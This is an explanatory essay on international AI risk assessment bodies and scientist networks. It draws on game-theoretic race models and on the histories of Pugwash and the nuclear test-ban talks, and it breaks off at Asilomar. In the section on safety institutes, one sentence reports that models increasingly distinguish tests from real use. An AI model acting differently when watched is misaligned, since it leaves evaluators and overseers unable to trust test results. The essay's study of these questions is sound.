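# International scientific bodies and scientist networks as a way of managing the risks of AI

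## Why countries might need shared science about AI risk

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists from different countries have met to judge how dangerous a technology is and to advise governments about it. They have done this for nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, ozone-depleting chemicals and burning fossil fuels, and since 2023 they have built several bodies to do it for artificial intelligence. Some work through assessment bodies, which are organisations that mainly produce scientific assessments. In these structured reviews, experts judge what existing research shows, and how surely, to inform decision-makers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known assessment body. Another, a United Nations panel of 40 experts on AI, first met in March 2026. Other scientists belong to scientist networks, whose members meet or act together on a public risk in a personal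 capacity.

Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, to make these models, developers run enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes out rules for the tasks. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, data and specialised labour. Few organisations can afford that, and the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) are mostly American or Chinese.

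An AI model can harm people outside the country where it was trained. Customers can use it over the internet from almost anywhere, and a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take them back. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI models in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a pathogen released in one country can spread to the rest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that national regulation may fail to protect even the country that enacts it. The paper also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so an ability that only a handful of laboratories can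 develop at first will probably spread to others.

### Knowledge of risk as a public good

Few governments can check these dangers for themselves. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists such institutes, or similar bodies, in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Even these work with immature tools. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and the British institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Most of the world's governments have no institute and must rely on what a company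 or another state tells them.

These governments lack what economists call a global public good, something that benefits every country and that no country can be kept from using. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay for it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) define such a good by two properties. One country's use must leave just as much for the others, which rules out ocean fish, and nobody must be able to shut a country out, which rules out a satellite network. A published assessment of AI risk has both properties.

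Suppose such an assessment costs 10 units and is worth 1 unit to each of 30 countries. Together they would gain 30 units at a cost of 10, but a country that paid alone would lose 9, so none would. If all 30 split the cost equally, each would pay a third of a unit and end up two-thirds of a unit ahead, but each would do better still if the other 29 paid and it read the result for free. Any 11 countries that bound themselves to share the cost equally would still come out slightly ahead, whatever the other 19 did. A single country would pay for everything if it valued the assessment at more than 10 units. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good regardless of what others contribute.

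They also see limits to treating AI safety as a public good. Computing power and trained specialists are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. Some safety research makes models more capable as well as safer, which gives a state a motive to keep it secret. Calling safety everybody's responsibility may also excuse the few companies and states that create most of the danger. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for knowledge of the dangers, and even then it holds only once that knowledge is published. A test result that stays in a company's files is what economists call a club good, like the satellite network, because using it does not use it up but the company can exclude everyone else.

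### What shared facts can change between rivals

Distrust is a more serious problem than free-riding. If the US government announced that a type of Chinese model was too dangerous to build, the Chinese government would suspect a commercial or military motive, and the US government would suspect the same of a Chinese announcement. A joint assessment might overcome that suspicion. How much it could then achieve depends on what the two sides stand to gain. A simple example with invented numbers shows this, using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices.

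Two countries, A and B, each choose to develop AI carefully or to race. The middle column gives their payoffs when neither believes that racing does any general harm. The right-hand column gives their payoffs when both accept evidence that any racing by either country lowers everyone's payoff by 4.

| Choices | Payoffs to A and B, no known harm | Payoffs to A and B, racing costs everyone 4 |
|---|---|---|
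| Both careful | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A races, B careful | 8, 0 | 4, −4 |
| A careful, B races | 0, 8 | −4, 4 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |

With no known harm, A does better by racing whatever B does (8 beats 5, and 2 beats 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Once both accept the evidence of harm, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (5 beats 4), but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (−2 beats −4). Mutual care and mutual racing are now both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This second game is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. With these payoffs, a country should expect to do better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful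 is above two in three.

The required chance falls as the harm grows. If racing harms everyone by an amount *c*, the chance is 2/(*c* − 1), or 40 percent when *c* is 6 and 20 percent when *c* is 11. It never falls to zero, because in this example a country racing alone causes all the damage, and the careful country suffers that damage and also loses the race.

The evidence also has to persuade both sides. If A accepts the figure of 4 but B still thinks racing is harmless, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Good national science that convinces only one government therefore does not prevent a race. Each government has to believe the evidence and know that the other believes it, which is the best argument for producing it jointly.

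*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argue that the dangers of a race to very advanced AI already make the contest between the United States and China a trust dilemma. Others doubt that both countries are racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington has so far promoted the story of a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain.

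*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which one of two states is ahead and each chooses between racing and pausing. As the harm from losing control of the technology rises, the situation can shift from a race to a trust problem, and then to one where both states pause out of self-interest. In another possible outcome, the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Because the states act on the harm they perceive, a scientific assessment could affect their choices.

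Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two firms that can change speed at any moment. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed a slowly rising safety threshold. They mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to current positions. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, both racing and restraint are possible at middling risk, and restraint is the only equilibrium at high risk. The high-risk result is stronger than in the small example above, where racing is always stable, because these firms observe and respond to each other. A firm that stops can therefore count on fear of disaster to restrain its rival too.

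Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, however, catastrophe became more likely the more rivals knew about each other's progress. The models probably disagree because of timing. Armstrong's players choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's players can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Either way, facts about how dangerous a technology is have different effects from facts about who is ahead, and the case for sharing facts about danger is more secure.

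### The evidence dilemma

Nobody can measure the figure of 4 directly. It might represent a 10 percent chance of losing 40. If the countries put that chance at 5 percent, the expected harm is 2 and both keep racing, but at 15 percent it is 6 and care becomes a reasonable bet. Informed estimates differ enough to support either choice. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent for the risk of catastrophe from racing. They also cite median forecasts of human extinction near 5 percent, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale.

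Governments that act early on AI must rely on thin evidence and may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Time alone does not resolve it, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. A scientific assessment cannot remove the dilemma, but it can sort risks by the kind of evidence behind them, so that a minister can tell well-documented harms, such as fraud with AI-generated content, from dangers that rest on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument. Where the evidence is weakest, governments can then start with cheap and reversible measures.

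### How scientists influence events

Besides establishing shared facts, scientists can influence events by building trust between rivals, which in the example means raising each side's estimate that the other will hold back. They usually do this through track-two dialogue, in which people from rival states meet unofficially, speak freely and report back to their governments. Because scientists can't commit their governments, as officials may, they can admit a worry or try out an idea with little risk, but their governments can also ignore whatever they agree. When Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice, Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the meeting to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 appeal for scientists of East and West to meet over nuclear weapons.

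Scientists can also write rules for their own field that restrain risky work before any government acts. They can test systems, replacing a developer's assurance with a measurement, though for now a rough one. A legislature can pass a law under which a formal warning from experts starts an official procedure. Scientists can also do research together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge, and compares them with the safety information that the rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share. In the two-country example, joint research could reduce how much a country loses by being careful on its own, which evidence of harm cannot do. If that loss fell from 4 to less than 2, mutual racing would stop being stable.

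*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, is the standard account of how expert advice travels between governments. In it, the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, groups of experts whose advice reaches several governments. By his definition, the members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and hence which policies might help, standards for deciding what counts as valid knowledge, and a set of policy problems they work on.

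Haas argued that leaders turn to such experts when they are unsure where their country's interests lie, and often only when a crisis prompts them. If the same community influences several governments, their policies tend to converge, and its influence lasts longer where its members gain positions in ministries and international secretariats. The contributors to the issue looked for this effect in arms control, whaling, ozone protection and other fields. They compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where experts were active with countries where they were not.

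Haas accepted that the distribution of power among states still governs how much influence experts have. One study in the issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that agreement among experts mattered only in areas removed from the main political fight. When experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the matter. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, later complained that most research on the idea had been limited to groups of scientists and to single cases. Single cases are a poor guide to how often governments ignore their experts.

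AI researchers only partly fit the definition. Many share a purpose, but Ho and colleagues noted significant disagreement among experts about the dangers, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Researchers are also unlikely to have agreed on standards of validity, given the current state of testing.

Whether an assessment gets used depends on more than the quality of its science. Cash and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), found that efforts to put science to use tend to work better when they increase the credibility, relevance (which they call salience) and legitimacy of information at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on volcanic warnings. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as credible if it meets accepted scientific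 standards, relevant if it helps users with decisions they face, and legitimate if the process behind it was fair and took account of the values and interests of those concerned.

A report by one country's AI safety institute could be excellent science on an urgent question and still fail to persuade a rival government, because the rival had no part in it. Including more countries in a scientific panel helps with this, but Ho and colleagues warn that broad representation may make it harder for a panel to reach a meaningful consensus on a subject as contested as AI.

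### Four kinds of institution

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, grouped possible international AI bodies into four types. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate. It would have far less published research to assess, and if states nominated the experts, there would be no mature discipline to protect the science from the states' interests. Another, an AI Safety Project, would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory. Leading researchers would work together on making AI reliable and hard to misuse, with large computing resources and access to AI companies' models. The companies might well refuse that access, since anyone who can study a model closely may be able to copy it. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the developers building the systems.

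An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, much like the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. However, standards are slow to negotiate while AI develops quickly, and states may not want to join. Other states might encourage them to join by refusing AI imports from jurisdictions without international certification, just as states close their airspace to flights from uncertified jurisdictions. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot afford to develop it, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. This might also spread dangerous capabilities, and countries without the infrastructure and training to use AI would benefit little from access.

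Only the Commission and the Safety Project mainly produce knowledge, and Ho and colleagues saw them as an obvious pair. The Governance Organization depends on that knowledge, because states that dispute whether a risk exists have little reason to adopt strict standards against it. Ho and colleagues judged the Commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that a body with broad political representation could reach consensus and suggested that less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

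### Experts without a mandate

The general objection to these bodies is that an unelected panel of scientists has no democratic mandate to decide for the world which risks matter and how much risk is tolerable, because those judgements belong to citizens and their representatives. The usual reply is that experts only inform these decisions. The IPCC, for example, aims to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, which means it describes the evidence and the effects of options without recommending one. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI commission might adopt this approach, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

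The reply is sound, but it does not cover the choice of questions. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition discussed. The narrower scope followed wide consultation and was meant to complement other assessments. It was still a judgement about what deserves attention, and a government whose citizens suffer mainly from biased software might have judged differently. In Haas's account, experts also frame the debate and help states work out their interests, as well as supplying facts.

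Governments can take back some of this power by setting the questions and approving the summaries, as they do at the IPCC. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that too much government involvement undermines an assessment's scientific credibility, while too little can leave it irrelevant to policymakers.

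## Pugwash: scientists from both sides of the Cold War

Pugwash, the best-known scientist network of the Cold War, grew partly out of worry about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, code-named Bravo, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. He and ten other scientists and intellectuals had signed it, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. It called for scientists from all countries to meet and judge how far the new weapons threatened human survival.

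The meeting took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had planned to host it, but the Suez crisis prevented this, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a conference in his birthplace, the Canadian village of Pugwash. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, including seven from the United States, three from the Soviet Union, three from Japan and one from China. The conferences have continued since then under the village's name.

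### How the meetings worked

The organisers invited people by name, and participants spoke for themselves, not for a government. Sessions were closed, and participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it. Many could also reach their governments. The Soviet group in 1962 included Vasily Emelyanov, who had run the state atomic energy committee until 1961. Henry Kissinger came from the United States, and William Penney, a central figure in the test-ban talks, came from Britain. At times the American participants stayed in close touch with the White House because this gave them more standing with their foreign counterparts, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

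The physicist Freeman Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, described that year's small conference in Cambridge. Five working groups of ten to fifteen people met in undergraduates' sitting rooms, and pairs of delegates walked in the college gardens between sessions. Dyson's group discussed how to keep the peace in a disarmed world, a subject remote from the official negotiations in Geneva, and for three days its members talked freely. On the fourth day the Soviet members wanted an agreed text to take home and began bargaining hard, and the group produced a summary of points that nobody disputed. Another group, whose subject was being negotiated in Geneva, fared worse and spent its time defending official positions.

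The meetings still let ideas pass from one side to the other. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, written for a few colleagues, the American strategist Donald Brennan (1963) described his conversations at Cambridge and at a larger London conference straight afterwards. He had suggested to several Soviet participants that nuclear weapons could carry combination locks, with the combination held at a distant headquarters, so that a desperate field commander could not fire them on his own authority. Most showed no interest, but the physicist Lev Artsimovich studied a sketch of the idea, objected that the headquarters would become a tempting target, and put the sketch in his pocket. Brennan was sure the idea was new to Artsimovich but could not tell whether the Soviet military already had such locks.

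Brennan also saw limits on what his Soviet colleagues could do. They wanted a joint journal on arms control, but said with visible reluctance that a Russian edition could not be sold freely in the Soviet Union, at least at first. The other editors dropped the plan.

### The official experts and their earthquakes

By then, governments had also brought scientists from both sides together officially. In July 1958, American, British, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether anyone could detect cheating on a nuclear test ban. The two superpowers disagreed from the start about its purpose. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet side considered the treaty all but settled and the technical talks a formality, whereas the Americans thought the talks would determine whether a treaty was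 feasible.

The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because only seismic waves would reveal them and earthquakes make seismic waves too. The one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. A control system therefore needed many stations, close enough to the source to detect that first movement above the background noise.

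The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650. Penney offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave inspectors with 20 unexplained events to visit each year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one. On 21 August the experts recommended a system similar to this, but left open whether a suspicious event would trigger an inspection automatically or whether each power could veto it.

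The experts' estimates rested on one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in the Hardtack II series, and the following January its negotiators announced that the estimates were wrong. For an explosion of a given size, there seemed to be ten to fifteen times as many equivalent earthquakes as the experts had assumed, and Penney's network would reach its 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would look like five-kiloton tests. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavern would make its signal up to 300 times weaker, though an official American panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

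The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a warning to officials from James Fisk, who had led the American experts, that more tests might change the figures again. The Soviet delegates at first refused to consider the new data, arguing that the seismometers differed from those the conference had specified. When experts from the three nuclear powers met again at the end of 1959, they could not write a joint report and attached separate national statements.

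The revised figures turned out to be further from the truth than the original ones. Romney's figure of 100 to 500 should have been about zero, as seismologists knew by the early 1970s. Part of the error lay in the conversion from magnitude, *m*, to explosive yield, *Y*, in kilotons. American experts in 1960 used

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*,

so that magnitude 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, researchers later found

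*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*,

which makes the same tremor an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons. The hard rock there carries the waves far better, so small Soviet tests were much easier to detect than the Americans believed.

A clue came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter rejected the report because it lacked confirming details. Each side had now dismissed a measurement it had no part in making, although the Soviet one was sound and would have helped the case for a treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that Penney's network, which was never built, would have monitored events about ten times smaller than the Americans were demanding in 1963.

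### Sealed stations and the number of inspections

By 1962 the dispute had narrowed to inspections on Soviet soil, which the United States called essential and the Soviet Union called spying. At the London Pugwash conference that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. An international authority would periodically collect the boxes and read the records. With that much data, they wrote, the control commission would need "very few on-site inspections" (reported in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, FAS 1962).

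An American panel had already recommended unmanned stations in 1959, and American negotiators had mentioned them as a supplement to manned posts. But this time Soviet scientists had endorsed the idea, and their government took it up. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested two or three such stations. John F. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the Pugwash suggestions deserved intensive development but that his scientists wanted far more stations.

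Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that 100 well-placed seismic monitoring boxes would cut the unexplained events above magnitude 4.0 in the Soviet Union from 75 a year to perhaps 20. Six or ten boxes might achieve half that improvement, leaving nearly 50. Someone would also have to check that the boxes had been installed honestly. If one in ten had been rigged, ten random visits would have about two chances in three of finding a rigged one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent). Wiesner advised Kennedy to discuss the boxes if the Soviet side raised them, but thought they could not replace inspections.

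In December, after a year of refusing any inspections, Khrushchev offered three sites for boxes and accepted two or three inspections a year. He seems to have thought this would settle the matter, because he believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected the figure and complained that the three sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, where boxes were most needed. He also distanced himself from the Pugwash statement, writing that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves and that "none were seismologists". Because the scientists spoke as individuals, they could suggest the idea without permission, but Kennedy could also disown it.

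The offers, in inspections a year on Soviet territory, moved as follows.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | about 20 | no fixed number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

American and Soviet officials met ten times in January 1963, mostly with the British present. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a technical exchange in which the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and both sides compared noise levels at possible sites for boxes. The Americans thought seven boxes in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviet side would accept only three and ended the talks on 31 January. The final American figure of seven inspections, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, came a few weeks later.

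On the figures of the time, the gap between three and seven inspections a year mattered. If a few boxes left 48 events a year unexplained and five of those were secret tests, inspecting seven events at random would give a 56 percent chance of finding at least one test, while inspecting three would give a 29 percent chance. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many thought even seven too few. The technical part of the dispute soon became moot. In 1963 seismologists reported that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size, and by the late 1960s this method could identify nearly all the events the negotiators had argued about.

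In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and in ten days agreed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspections, control posts or black boxes. Fallout dropped sharply, but the arms race did not slow. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

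The record suggests that Pugwash played a smaller part in the treaty than Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, claimed in 1965 when he called its role essential. The scientists brought the Soviet government back to discussing equipment on its own territory, and perhaps made it easier for Khrushchev to offer inspections again. But their proposal was for a comprehensive ban, and the governments agreed on a partial one precisely because it did not need what the scientists had proposed.

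### Missile defence

Pugwash has a better claim to have changed minds about missile defence. In the early 1960s the Soviet government saw systems for shooting down incoming missiles as harmless. In September 1962 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed letting the two superpowers keep anti-missile missiles and a limited number of long-range missiles during disarmament.

American scientists argued that missile defences were dangerous because nuclear peace depended on each side being able to strike back. If each side had 1,000 missiles and a defence that could stop 150, 850 would still get through in a full attack. But a country that struck first and destroyed 80 percent of its rival's missiles would face only 200 in return, and could stop most of them. In a crisis both sides would be tempted to shoot first, and in quieter times each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's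 defence. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. Later that year Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who often attended the meetings, argued in print for anti-missile systems. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case when President Lyndon Johnson put it to him in person.

Five years later, in 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. During those five years, American and Soviet scientists had kept discussing the subject at Pugwash and in a smaller study group that had grown out of it. Kissinger, who had sat in on part of a lunch with Talensky in 1962, was by then Richard Nixon's national security adviser and the chief American architect of the treaty.

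Emanuel Adler's article *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), in the same journal issue as Haas's essay on epistemic communities, traces the origins and spread of arms-control theory. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory around 1960, and several of them brought it into American policy when they took posts under Kennedy. Adler argues that it then spread to Soviet experts and officials through Pugwash and similar contacts, and gave the two governments a common understanding on which to negotiate. The American half of this history is easier to document. The Americans never all agreed, however. Brennan, who had taken arms-control ideas to Cambridge, later became a prominent advocate of missile defence.

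### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Scientists returned to the test ban in the 1980s. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that a ban could not be verified, and said the Soviet Union had probably broken an earlier limit of 150 kilotons. That accusation depended on the old problem of converting seismic signals into explosive yields. By the later formulas, a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have produced the same signal as a test of about 470 kilotons in Nevada. American analysts allowed for the difference but disagreed about how large it was.

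In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near Soviet and American nuclear test sites. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site. The Soviet government had resisted such monitoring for nearly thirty years. The project came out of the same sort of contacts as Pugwash, although Pugwash did not run it. Its main Soviet sponsor, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, advised Gorbachev directly.

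The stations showed that the region was seismically quiet and that its rock carried high-frequency waves well, both of which make small explosions easier to detect. They did not record Soviet nuclear tests, because the hosts had the instruments switched off when testing resumed in 1987. The US government did not change its position on a test ban. But after 1986 it was hard to claim that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign instruments, and in 1988 the two governments officially measured explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 they ratified the 150-kiloton limit on tests signed in 1974.

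### How much of this was influence?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He set out to refute the view that such networks were negligible and that Ronald Reagan alone ended the Cold War. He interviewed participants and worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee, and found that Soviet scientists had carried arguments about the test ban and missile defence from the meetings to their leaders.

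He also explained why they succeeded at some times and not others. Power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that outsiders' ideas rarely reached the top, but an idea that persuaded the leader could become policy quickly. In the United States, outsiders could get a hearing more easily, but getting a decision was harder. Dyson had noticed the same contrast at Cambridge, where the Soviet scientists could not believe that a government might be unable to carry out its own decisions.

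The archives need careful reading. Evangelista considers a 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash, by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, one of the most useful documents. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the signing of the ABM Treaty to persuade the authorities to keep supporting the group, so he had a strong reason to claim success.

Pugwash's own claims deserve the same caution. According to an article in Pugwash's newsletter (1964), there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired Gromyko's 1962 proposal to keep a limited number of missiles. The timing fits, since Gromyko spoke two weeks after the London conference. But only weeks earlier, Dyson had reported from Cambridge that the Soviet participants rejected exactly this kind of half-measure. Either they changed their minds very quickly or their government was preparing the proposal without telling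 them.

State interests explain much of what happened. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders, fallout had become a political problem, and a partial test ban left both militaries free to test underground. The American joint chiefs of staff supported the treaty on condition that such testing continued. By 1972 both governments also had reason to stop building missile defences. The Soviet Union had an expensive and limited system around Moscow and faced an American rival with better technology, while the US Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American system. But these interests do not fully explain the form of the deal. In 1967 the Soviet leadership still held that defence was good in itself, and a country that believed this might have asked for limits on offensive missiles only. To accept limiting defences first, it had to see the problem roughly as the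 American scientists did. The case for the scientists' influence is fairly good here, though Soviet officials could also have learned the argument from American publications and diplomats.

The meetings were also less independent than their rules implied. Governments in the Soviet bloc and China controlled who attended and often what they said. Evangelista and colleagues point out that the State Department, for a time, forbade some American advisers to meet Soviet scientists privately through Pugwash. Many in Washington regarded Pugwash as a Communist front, and a Senate subcommittee published a hostile study in 1961. The suspicion had some basis. Dyson, who was sympathetic, wrote that the London conference's public statement went very far towards endorsing the official Soviet plan for rapid disarmament. Joseph Rotblat, who founded Pugwash with Russell and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize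 with it, later conceded that a few Soviet participants had come to push the party line but said most were genuine scientists.

State control also had an advantage, because the Soviet government might listen to the scientists it trusted enough to send abroad when they returned. Scientists from countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union had less influence on the agenda. In the 1960s the Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while the American and Soviet delegates mostly discussed how to make deterrence safer.

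### Pugwash on AI

Pugwash has recently begun to address AI, mainly in relation to nuclear weapons. After its conference in Hiroshima in November 2025, Pugwash (2025) warned that AI and other new technologies could shorten the time for decisions and so raise the risk of accidental war. It said countries needed a common understanding of how militaries use AI before they could set specific standards.

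On 13 July 2026 Pugwash brought 20 specialists, some of them from industry, to Rome. Its report, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), is not a consensus statement. Its most useful point is that requiring a human to approve any nuclear launch, a common demand, may mean little if an AI system selects the information, frames the options and leaves only a few minutes to choose. Decision-makers would also need independent assessments and enough time to reject the system's advice. The report proposes an early agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even before anyone knows how to verify it. It also warns that arms control cannot be applied to AI unchanged, because private companies develop much of the technology and it has many other uses.

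Pugwash then helped to organise a three-day gathering of Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and people from the AI industry on Vatican grounds. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reported that they adopted a declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Their appeal is closer to the manifesto of 1955 than to the black boxes of 1962, which came with a design that government scientists could test and cost. According to the Rome workshop's report, the next step should be practical proposals on verification and transparency.

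## Asilomar and after: researchers setting rules for their own field

The Pugwash scientists worried about weapons that governments controlled, but in the early 1970s molecular biologists found a possible danger in their own laboratories, where they could stop work without asking anyone. They had learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and let bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a tumour-virus researcher, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

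By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method for recombining DNA that many laboratories could soon use. Worried biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg chaired its committee. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

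The letter had no legal force, yet nobody was found to have broken the pause during the seven months it lasted. Complying required little sacrifice. Few laboratories could do the experiments yet, and several of their leaders had signed the letter. The committee had also called for an international meeting, so nobody was giving up the work indefinitely.

### Matching containment to risk

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that its purpose was to review progress in the field and discuss how to deal with the hazards. About 150 people came from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union, and roughly a third were from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, joined by a few lawyers and a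 group of journalists.

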